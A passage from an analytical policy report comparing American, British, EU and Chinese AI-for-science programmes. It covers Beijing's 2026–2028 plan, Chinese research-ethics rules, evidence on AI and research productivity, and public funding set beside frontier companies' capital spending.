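The city of Beijing's July 2024 AI plan covered scientific research. In 2025, the city adopted what Science and Technology Daily (2025) called China's first local policy dedicated to AI for science, with 17 tasks. Less than a year later, on June 30, 2026, it issued a new plan for 2026–2028 with 18 tasks. A leading group of the city's Communist Party committee issued the new plan (Hua, 2026), whereas government offices had issued the previous one.

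The tasks fall into five areas, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026):

1. **Autonomous laboratories.** The city will support new laboratories, AI upgrades for large facilities and instruments, and AI agents for research.
2. **Showcase applications.** These cover high-energy physics, materials science, medicine, life sciences, quantum technology and breeding.
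3. **Scientific models.** Work on basic theory supports general scientific models, which in turn support specialized models for each field.
4. **Data.** The city will collect research data from many sources and turn them into standardized, reusable datasets.
5. **People and partnerships.** The tasks here include training, international exchanges and computing power.

The laboratories are supposed to work in a loop between "dry" research on computers and "wet" research with real materials, much like the Genesis platform's closed loop. Beijing Daily's *北京将打造全球科学智能创新中枢！最新实施方案* (2026) reported that the city wants the whole process, from hypothesis to discovery, to run on its own.

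The AI for Science Institute in Beijing and the company DP Technology have built a platform called the Bohr Research Space Station. Scientists can already use it to review papers, have an agent choose an experimental route, and control more than 1,800 kinds of instruments with ordinary written instructions. The platform has over 4.5 million users, but that figure doesn't show how many use it for experiments rather than literature searches.

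The city also has 17 of the country's 20 national scientific data centers. It plans to build a center of its own and write rules for managing scientific data. Those rules may matter as much as the laboratories if they get separate institutes to use the same formats.

It will be hard to judge in 2028 whether the new plan has succeeded, because the goals that the city and the newspapers report are "major original breakthroughs" and a global center for AI-driven science, and the city could claim a breakthrough without defining the term. By contrast, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's consultation draft for the 2025 policy, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, proposed serving at least 100 organizations and creating at least eight showcase applications by 2027.

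### What is known about the money

The main documents contain few figures, and none that isolates AI for science:

| Program | Published funding |
|---|---|
| AI Plus opinions | No sum; a promise of more government funding and long-term investment |
| Science ministry's priorities | No figure for AI in the press accounts; total national research spending was 3.92 trillion yuan in 2025 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences plan | No sum in the press account |
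| Beijing's 2026–2028 plan | "Diversified funding policies" for autonomous laboratories, with no amount in the city's summary |

China's total spending on research and development, including by companies, is 3.92 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of its GDP. That is about $582 billion at the exchange rate Xinhua used. Even a thousandth of it would be $582 million, about twice the budget of the main Genesis call, so the total is too broad to indicate whether China spends a little or a lot on AI for science.

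The money also comes through several channels. NSFC funds research projects, the academy runs its institutes, and provinces and cities can add subsidies or computing time. The State Council wants state-owned investment funds to contribute "patient capital", which can wait years for a return. Private investors are another source. China's equity investment market raised more than 1 trillion yuan in new funds in the first half of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier, though that money is for all kinds of companies.

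Vice minister Long Teng promised that central funding for basic research would keep rising, through both competitive grants and stable long-term support. He may well deliver, but without a separate budget line for AI, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase goes to AI or whether AI projects take money from other science. The same question came up over Genesis, but IFP could trace that money through public budgets.

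### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in its English translation of the opinions that the translator chose "safety", "security" or both each time the word appeared. "Security" in the English text may therefore cover accidents as well as hackers and spies.

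In the final item under basic support, translated as "Boost security capability levels", the State Council says it wants to protect models, data, infrastructure and applications. But the specific dangers it lists are models that nobody can explain, made-up answers and biased algorithms, which are mostly problems with the AI itself and would not be fixed by securing a data center.

The State Council asks officials to assess risks in advance, monitor AI, issue warnings and respond to emergencies. It also wants "categorized and graded management", meaning stricter oversight for riskier uses. This view of AI risk is broader than the Genesis order's. However, it only tells officials to build an oversight system, and sets no test that a scientist's model must pass. The item doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI agents that escape their operators' control.

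In October 2026, more than a year later, the Central Committee and the State Council repeated the instruction almost unchanged. In joint opinions reported in Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026), they called for building monitoring, warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

The city of Beijing may be better placed to turn such language into rules. It plans development standards and a graded evaluation for autonomous laboratories. Officials could use the standards and evaluation to set safety limits on agents, as Wright could in his review of robotic laboratories. The city's summary mentions no such limits and describes the standards as a way to support the laboratories' development.

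### Which rules bind scientists

The AI Plus opinions bind officials but not researchers. Researchers have to follow other rules, most of which apply whether or not the state funds their work.

China's filing system covers AI services offered to the public. Rules on algorithms from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023 require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In the opinions, the State Council asks for improvements to both procedures. But the 2023 rules exempt universities, research institutes and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a physics group that trains a model for its own work does not have to file anything under them.

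China's exemption depends on whether the public can use the model, whereas the research exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on the model's purpose. A platform with millions of users would find it harder to claim China's exemption than a single laboratory would. Even without the exemption, a service's duty to file depends on its influence on public opinion, so a model that could help design a toxin but has no effect on public debate could fall outside that duty.

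China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review that took effect in December 2023 and cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An institution that does sensitive research in life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee. Researchers need its approval for work that involves people or animals, or that could pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. For AI projects, the committee must also consider whether the model is reliable and controllable and whether the team has an emergency plan.

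Outside experts must also review seven kinds of high-risk research, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. An autonomous laboratory that handles dangerous chemicals could plausibly qualify, which would give China a check that the Genesis order lacks. The biological items on the list mostly concern new organisms, embryos and human reproductive cells, so they less clearly cover a model that designs proteins. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 separately requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research.

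The ethics measures come closer than anything in AI Plus to a requirement on the AI model itself. Their weakness is that the first reviewer is the institution's own committee, which decides whether a project is sensitive, and the institution may badly want the grant or the prestige. The review covers whether a model is controllable, but the measures don't prescribe a test for dangerous abilities. Violators can face penalties under other laws, so the review isn't optional, but a careless committee could approve a risky model without breaking any clear technical standard.

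### Chinese scientists on progress and obstacles

Chinese scientists who speak publicly about the programs are mostly enthusiastic, and many of them have a stake in the results. E Weinan, a mathematician at Peking University, praised Beijing's plan as a model for the country. He chairs the academic committee of the institute that helped build the Bohr platform. Xu Bo, whose institute works on ScienceOne, said the plan gave researchers a clear path for developing scientific models. Their remarks appeared in state-run newspapers, which rarely print harsh criticism of official policy, so the scientists' complaints are probably more informative than their praise.

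In Science and Technology Daily's *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*, E said that too few people understand both AI and a basic science, and that AI specialists lead many projects whose questions should come from scientists in the field. Xu called for closer cooperation between disciplines in 2023, so three years of national coordination don't seem to have solved the problem. E also thinks developers are wrong to add scientific skills to general-purpose models bit by bit, because hard problems in basic science need models with a different design. If he is right, the case for specialized scientific models is stronger than the case for relying on frontier AI.

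He expects engineering breakthroughs in independently developed intelligent laboratories between late 2026 and 2027. The prediction is useful because people can soon check it, although he didn't say what would count as a breakthrough.

Other scientists worry that AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them. Xinhua's *科学与健康丨从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026) cited Google DeepMind's AI, which predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2% of the predictions. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that most of AI's plausible-sounding hypotheses can't be verified and that scientists waste resources on unimportant ones. This is a good argument for Beijing's autonomous laboratories, which could test more predictions, though even a laboratory that can make a hundred materials a day would have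 to choose which of the hundreds of thousands to test.

Data are another obstacle. Science & Technology Review listed data quality, common standards and open sharing among the unsolved problems, along with building models that accurately capture physical laws. In its 2025 opinions, the State Council asked for shared datasets, but an institute that has spent years collecting data may see little reason to give them to rivals. The State Council also suggested compensating data owners or sharing revenue with them, which might help where the data have commercial value.

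Some Chinese researchers also raise safety concerns. ShanghaiTech University's *AI4S 的自主推理纪元* (2026), a strategy note on AI in research, lists regulating dual-use work among the field's challenges. Li argued that even an AI system that learns to improve itself can't settle on its own who is responsible for risks. Mo Fanyang, a deputy dean at Peking University who works on AI for science, told Xinhua that AI may eventually design experiments independently. For now, he said, scientists should choose the questions, and laboratories need safety limits, human checks and procedures for handling risks.

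## Does AI raise research productivity, and could a doubling be measured?

The governments behind all these programs assume that AI gets more discovery out of the same amount of research. As of late 2026, AI saves scientists time on many tasks and has solved famous problems in mathematics, but no reliable study shows that it has sped up a whole experimental field. The American target, a doubling of research productivity, would also be very hard to confirm because nobody has settled what to count.

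### How economists measure research productivity

Much of the worry that research is getting harder goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the product of two things, the number of researchers and how much each one contributes. Rearranged, this gives their definition:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

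They get the "effective" number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't look like extra effort.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is computer chips. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level, a drop of roughly 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell about 5% a year for the whole American economy since the 1930s, and about 3.5% a year for new drugs since 1970, with some recovery toward the end of the drug data.

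The result depends heavily on how productivity is defined. *Should-Read*, a short commentary from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, questioned why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 and going from 2 billion to 4 billion each count as one doubling, though the second step adds a million times as many transistors. If productivity were measured as transistors added per researcher, it would have risen more than 50,000-fold between those two steps, even with 18 times as many researchers.

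Percentage growth is still a reasonable measure for governments that care about living standards, which people compare in percentages. But "ideas are getting harder to find" doesn't mean that today's scientists achieve less than scientists did two generations ago.

### What a doubling in ten years would require

Meeting the American target of doubling research productivity in ten years would require growth of about 7.2% a year. If productivity is already falling, AI would have to stop that decline as well as produce the growth.

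The table shows how much the answer depends on which output is measured. The figures for drugs and the economy use Bloom and colleagues' rates of decline. Those for papers and patents are based on the assumption that output per researcher would otherwise stay flat.

| Output counted | Trend without AI | Change in trend needed | Year-ten productivity, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0% a year (assumed) | 7.2 percentage points | 2 times |
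| Patents | 0% a year (assumed) | 7.2 points | 2 times |
| New drugs | −3.5% a year | About 11 points | 2.9 times |
| Economic growth | −5% a year | About 12 points | 3.3 times |

The number of papers would be the easiest target to hit and the least informative, since AI can help people write more papers without discovering more. Patent counts have a similar weakness, because companies file patents partly to block rivals and AI can also draft applications.

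New drugs matter more to patients, but few are approved each year, and the number varies widely. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 37 in 2022 and 55 in 2023, an increase of nearly half, though nobody thinks research improved that much in a year. Development also takes so long that many of the drugs approved in 2035 will have been discovered before the Genesis Mission began.

Economic growth would be the most ambitious measure. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If all of that growth came from research, and the number of researchers stayed the same, doubling research productivity would raise growth to 4% a year. Economists would notice the increase, but would have trouble separating the effect of AI in laboratories from its effect in offices and factories.

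A productivity target can also be met without accelerating science. Productivity is the ratio of results to spending, so it rises when spending falls faster than results. A government could double the productivity of its research budget by halving the budget and keeping output the same.

### What scientists report

The most detailed recent survey appears in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked more than 600 scientists about their use of AI and analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

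That is a large saving, but much less than a doubling would require. Someone who can do 40 hours of work in 33 can produce at most 21% more in a full week. To double output, AI would have to save 20 of those 40 hours.

Even 21% is probably too high. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that the survey may include too many frequent AI users because its 637 scientists came from online panels. Codreanu told him that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output.

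In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data. A larger backlog isn't necessarily bad, since it gives a laboratory more hypotheses to choose from, but untested hypotheses are not yet discoveries.

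People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, experienced software developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so this result can't be used to estimate their effect today. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the results were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they are.

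*Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates the problem of measuring time saved with a story about Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Similarly, a survey might record the hours a scientist saved by using AI but miss the time spent correcting a wrong citation or flawed analysis found a year later.

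Expectations are higher than any of these measurements. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the question asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, so the answers are forecasts, which may turn out to be right.

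### What publication records show

Publication records don't rely on self-reports, and they cover far more people. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

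To see whether AI changes what scientists study, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that built on AI work also engaged 22% less with one another. The narrowing is most likely because scientists use AI where large datasets already exist.

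The 4.63% narrowing is real but modest, and it applies to AI papers, not to science as a whole. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the range of all research can't have shrunk by anywhere near that much. The effect could matter more as adoption grows. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may help scientists search near what they already know while discouraging them from looking further away, and concludes that theory alone can't determine the net effect on creativity.

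The threefold difference in output is harder to interpret. Most of the study period predates chatbots, and the methods that Hao and colleagues counted as AI include statistical techniques that few people would now call AI. More importantly, well-funded and ambitious scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison can't rule out differences that don't appear in a publication record.

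Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used software to detect AI-assisted writing and assumed that each scientist adopted language models with their first flagged paper. In the version published in *Science* (2025), output after adoption was 36% higher in a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, 53% higher in one for biologists and 60% higher in one for social scientists.

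In an abstract on the Université Paris-Saclay website, the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet later argued that the method produces apparent gains even when AI has no effect, because of how it dates adoption. If a scientist posts four papers in a busy month and one in a normal month, the software has four chances to flag one in the busy month, so it will tend to date her adoption to a period when she was already posting a lot. Her output then seems to jump at that point. It is unclear how much of the 36% to 60% comes from this artifact, but the problem makes the figures a weak basis for policy.

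More papers might not mean more knowledge. Before language models, clumsy writing often went with weaker research. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the pattern reverses among papers written with AI, where polished, complex prose often accompanies work that journals don't accept. Editors have therefore lost one quick clue to quality just as submissions are rising.

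### A randomized trial

A randomized trial can separate the effect of the tool from the kind of person who chooses it. Anthropic published one on December 7, 2026, in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The company's researchers recruited 960 quantitative social scientists who didn't regularly use coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The other 560 served as a control group. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports the main results after six months:

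| Outcome | Effect of free access |
|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more |
| Papers submitted or posted | 3.5% more (95% interval presumably: 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more) |
| Quality, as graded by an AI model | No difference |

Anthropic also followed 248 scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own. They posted 27% more papers than the non-adopters, and the grader rated their work higher. A study of publication records would have attributed the whole 27% to AI. Results from the randomized groups suggest that much of it came from existing differences between the scientists who adopted the agents and those who didn't.

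Coding agents could still help researchers finish papers, despite the trial's result. Six months is short in academic publishing, and the extra projects may become papers next year. Many people in the control group also used AI, which diluted the comparison. For data analysis, 42% of the treated group used it, as did 35% of the controls. But Anthropic sells the product, which makes a disappointing result more believable. Even the top of the range is 14.5%, and the trial covers work done mostly on a computer, where AI should help most.

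### The materials paper that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that for six months seemed to provide the missing evidence, with random assignment at a real company that made physical products. The paper covered more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company, which had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams. Members of those teams supposedly then discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications.

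On May 16, 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the "veracity of the research" in a paper discussed in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). An editor's note at the top of the article now includes MIT's statement.

*A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a policy essay from Google DeepMind, had already linked to the paper within weeks of the paper's release. The essay argued that policymakers could speed up AI's use in science and that no country had a comprehensive strategy for doing so. It also drew on AlphaFold and other work, so its argument doesn't depend on Toner-Rodgers alone. But a single student's preprint could become a standard reference because almost nobody else had measured AI's effect on output in an industrial laboratory.

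### Why a faster stage may barely shorten a project

Saving many hours on one task can produce a much smaller increase in finished papers, because the task is only part of a project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 20 of them for data analysis. If AI halves the analysis to 10 weeks, the project takes 90 weeks, and a team that does one such project after another would complete about 11% more of them.

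If a stage takes up a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes that stage *k* times as fast, the project takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* times as long as before. Further speedups help less and less because the other stages don't shrink. If the analysis took no time at all, the project would still last 80 weeks.

Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). If AI did all of that analysis instantly, output would rise by about 38%. To double output, AI would have to halve the total time research takes, whichever stages are shortened.

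The example may even be too optimistic, because speeding up one stage can slow down the next. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied software development at 718 companies. AI made programmers more productive, but not all of the gain reached the finished software. Colleagues had to review the extra code, reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The same could happen in science, where reviewers have no more time than before.

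AI could raise research productivity by improving scientists' choices, even if it didn't speed up their work. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI helped companies choose better candidates and the rate rose to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now. This is probably the best hope for doubling research productivity in medicine, but confirming it would take years of trial results.

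So far, scientists mostly use AI for tasks other than generating ideas. In the OpenAI study, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, found that generating ideas accounted for only a few percent of use, although the scientists surveyed considered ideas the most important part of making discoveries.

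### Mathematics and experimental biology

The most impressive results of 2026 come from fields with no laboratory stage. In September, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million reward. That month the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel also conceded a challenge he had set AI companies, which was to complete a calculation in a simplified theory of particle forces to a level of precision called nine loops. The calculation had seemed like too much work for anyone to carry out. According to von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), Anthropic's model did it within about a month.

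These discoveries are evidence that AI can do more than tidy up prose. As with AlphaFold, though, there was a reliable way to check the answers.

Experimental biology has had no comparable jump. Researchers have to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells to know whether the prediction was right. Cells take days to grow, mouse studies take months, and trials that measure survival have to follow patients long enough to see whether they live longer. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Even AlphaFold had brought no clear increase in early drug discovery by 2024.

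Suppose, for example, that it takes four years to get a drug ready for human trials and another seven to test it in people and win approval. Cutting the first stage to 100 days, as the British government hopes to do, would save almost four years. That would be very good for patients, but it would shorten the whole process by only about a third.

Anthropic tried to estimate the gap between fields with an economic model. The figures below come from a news report on the study, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). They show research output as a multiple of its present level with the same budget.

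| Field | Current AI, used by everyone | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Laboratory scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which explains most of the difference in the last column. None of these gains has been observed. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials, so the chemistry figures are probably too high. But the pattern is plausible. If computing doubles its output and chemistry gains 40%, whether "American science" has met a national target of doubling depends on how much weight each field gets.

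Even in theoretical subjects, someone has to pick a question worth answering. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes building a set of AI tools for exact calculations and letting Claude look for uses in other sciences. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but many of the connections, though correct, were not very interesting. The work improved after experts in those fields steered it toward questions they cared about. Schwartz also says that scientists who read about AI solving famous problems often feel a disconnect between those reports and their experience of trying it on their own problems.

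The programs' interest in autonomous laboratories therefore looks sensible, since robots can run the physical experiments that language models can't. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validation the biggest question for science funders as AI generates more ideas. But the robots are expensive, and each handles a narrow range of experiments.

### What the programs count as success

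None of the governments has adopted a measure of research productivity that could confirm a doubling. Their published measures are of other kinds:

| Program | What officials promise or track | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | A doubling of productivity; annual reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes; numerical targets for some challenges | A baseline and a definition of output |
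| AI for Science Strategy (UK) | Trial-ready drugs within 100 days; a survey of how scientists use AI; yearly reviews of the computing calls | Whether patients get drugs sooner and whether other sciences speed up |
| AI in science strategy (EU) | A doubling of AI spending; counts of publications, important models and datasets | Results per euro |
| AI Plus (China) | Adoption of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Any target for discovery |

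The missing American baseline becomes a bigger problem every year. Officials could still reconstruct 2025 spending, papers and patents from existing records, but they can't go back and measure how long a typical experiment took or how many hypotheses were waiting to be tested. Paper counts are also becoming harder to compare over time, because a paper written with AI in 2035 may represent much less work than one from 2025.

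Narrower measures would be more useful. The Department of Energy could report the cost of finding a way to separate samarium from an old magnet using its new platform, alongside the cost for chemists working without it. The RNA project could publish its cost per solved structure. For models that predict materials or drugs, the share of predictions that experiments confirm would be more informative than the number of predictions. These measures wouldn't add up to a national figure, but they would be hard to inflate by publishing more papers.

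Governments could also run randomized comparisons, because they turn away thousands of qualified scientists. If reviewers for the next Genesis call can't tell which proposals near the cutoff are better, the Department of Energy could choose among them by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers for several years. The UK could do the same with computing time. Anthropic ran a similar comparison with 960 scientists, about 80% of whom answered its final survey. The free access it provided cost roughly $200 for each person in the treated group.

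## What the programs pay for and how far they advance frontier AI

None of the programs spends enough to make much difference to the companies that build frontier AI. All the federal commitments announced for the Genesis Mission add up to about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend on buildings and equipment every two and a half days in 2026. If the programs advance frontier AI, they probably do it mainly through data, laboratories, purchases and political support.

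### The programs compared

The dollar figures below assume $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, close to the rates in late 2025. The US AI Action Plan has no funding of its own, so it is not in the table.

| Program | Announced sum and period | Dollars a year | New or existing money | Compute, data, laboratories and people | Role of frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US), Energy Department's main awards | $614 million, partly over three years | $205 million to $614 million | Mostly existing; at most $265 million new | $320 million for the platform and $294 million for projects; no further split | Supply models and computing time; join project teams |
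| AI for Science Strategy (UK) | Up to £137 million, 2026–2030 | About $45 million | Part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan | No full split; separate budgets cover most computing | No fixed role; the government will "explore" access to their tools |
| RAISE pilot (EU) | €107 million, 2026–27 | About $62 million | Existing Horizon Europe money | 70% people, 30% laboratories; up to €600 million more for compute; no separate sum for data | Mistral and Google DeepMind have made pledges |
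| AI Plus and related plans (China) | No total published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The Chinese Academy of Sciences builds its own general scientific model |

The lower American figure applies if the department spends the money evenly over three years, and the higher one applies if it spends it all in one year.

Governments rank differently under a broader definition of AI-for-science spending. Horizon Europe put about €0.7 billion (roughly $800 million) into AI in science in 2025, most of it outside RAISE. That is more than the Energy Department's $614 million, even if the department spent it all in one year. UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI of every kind comes to about $520 million a year. China's spending could be above or below any of these figures. So it's not clear which government spends the most on AI for science.

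The White House's figure of more than $5 billion can't be converted to a yearly rate because it has no stated period and includes datasets and facilities. AIP's science policy newsletter, *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), reported parts of the total, including more than $250 million from the Energy Department for research awards and over $100 million from NASA over the next few years. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, adds the National Science Foundation's $400 million for 20 remotely programmable laboratories, $83 million for data centers and services, and $100 million for new datasets.

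If all of these count toward the total, they account for just under half of it. The Defense Department provides more than 60% of the traceable money, and most of its share depends on the unfinished 2027 budget.

The largest item the government added in October 2026 was a $1.8 billion initiative by the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department and the research organization Biohub to build virtual models of cells, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). The models are meant to predict how diseases develop and how the body responds to treatment, so this money would go to specialized scientific tools. IANS doesn't specify how much of the money is public.

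### Public money beside private spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four companies' latest forecasts of their 2026 capital spending. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $83 million an hour. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and gives a total of as much as $828 billion.

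| Public commitment | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | About 1½ hours |
| UK AI for Science Strategy, all years | About 2 hours |
| Energy Department's main Genesis awards | About 7 hours |
| EU money for time on gigafactories | About 8 hours |
| All announced federal commitments to Genesis | About 2½ days |

The comparison is inexact because some of the companies' money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and equipment lasts for years, while a grant may pay a scientist's salary for one year. The total also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, although they rent much of their computing from companies it includes. But even if only a tenth of the spending were for frontier AI, that tenth would be more than ten times the $5 billion.

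Public money adds very little to the frontier companies' budgets, and they would build nearly the same models without it. But funding from the UK's Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million, could decide whether a start-up survives.

The stated value of the companies' pledges to Genesis is greater than that of the Energy Department's main awards. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven partners pledged $2.4 billion in October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

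These pledges are harder to value than cash. Nvidia's $1 billion is spread over five years, an average of $200 million a year. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, reports that it covers university research, quantum computing and support for cloud providers that serve the government, and that Nvidia won't disclose the split. Microsoft had promised $60 million in July, with $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and the rest in engineering and other support. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called Microsoft's pledge "a mere drop in the bucket". The $60 million equals about three hours of the company's capital spending.

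### Other ways to advance frontier AI

A government could still give the companies something they can't easily buy. It could do this in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

One way the programs could help frontier developers is by providing data, including feedback from experts. For example, a chemist might ask a model how to make a compound, then explain why the solvent it suggested would destroy the compound. A company that keeps the exchange has a hard question, a wrong answer and a specialist's correction, which is the kind of training material it might otherwise pay experts to write. The clearest example of a program offering data is the microelectronics challenge, in which the Energy Department plans to pair "frontier AI with large fabrication and test datasets", according to the White House. One aim of the challenge is more efficient chips for AI computing,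 which could also help frontier developers. But there seems to be no public case of a company training its next general-purpose model on Genesis data or on scientists' corrections.

Robotic laboratories could provide another kind of feedback. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check huge numbers of attempts. A robotic laboratory can also check a proposed material or enzyme, but far more slowly. The best example of public funding for this is the National Science Foundation's 20 programmable laboratories, which will each get an average of $5 million a year. They should be useful to scientists and specialized models, but they would produce very few results by the standards of frontier training. I expect the effect on general-purpose models to be small for several years, unless companies get priority or the laboratories become much cheaper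 to run.

Governments are also customers. Nvidia, a donor to Genesis, is building the Energy Department's largest supercomputer for science, at Argonne. The department wanted to buy much more. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its rejected request for $1.2 billion was mainly for three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and would have reused money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. The same budget request would have cut the Office of Science by 13%. If Congress had agreed, hardware suppliers would have gained while many scientists lost funding.

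Free credits can also turn laboratories into paying customers. When Microsoft's three years of free credits end, a laboratory that has built its software around Microsoft's cloud will have to pay, find another donor or move its work elsewhere. The main Genesis call also required large teams to have a private partner, though that partner could be a fusion company with no interest in selling AI.

Some public money goes directly to research on general AI, including the "self-improving" models that Congress asked for in 2025, UKRI's two new AI laboratories and the EU's proposed "moonshot". These projects could matter more than their budgets suggest, because a good idea can spread to every developer. Asad Ramzanali told Tech Policy Press that advances in AI may also come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who use it in new ways. According to a White House fact sheet, Trump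 signed an order in September replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the new phrase in recent American announcements isn't evidence of research on general AI.

The last way is political, because a program that promises cures and cheap energy gives officials an attractive reason to remove rules or speed up data-center construction. insideHPC reported that the Energy Department linked its December 2025 agreements with 24 organizations to Trump's order on "removing barriers" to AI. In a 2025 memo on Genesis, the House Republican Policy Committee began the background section with the same order, crediting it with revoking or revising "burdensome requirements" from the Biden administration. In both cases, officials presented deregulation and AI for science as parts of one policy. This doesn't show that Genesis caused any rule to be removed, since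 the order came ten months before the program.

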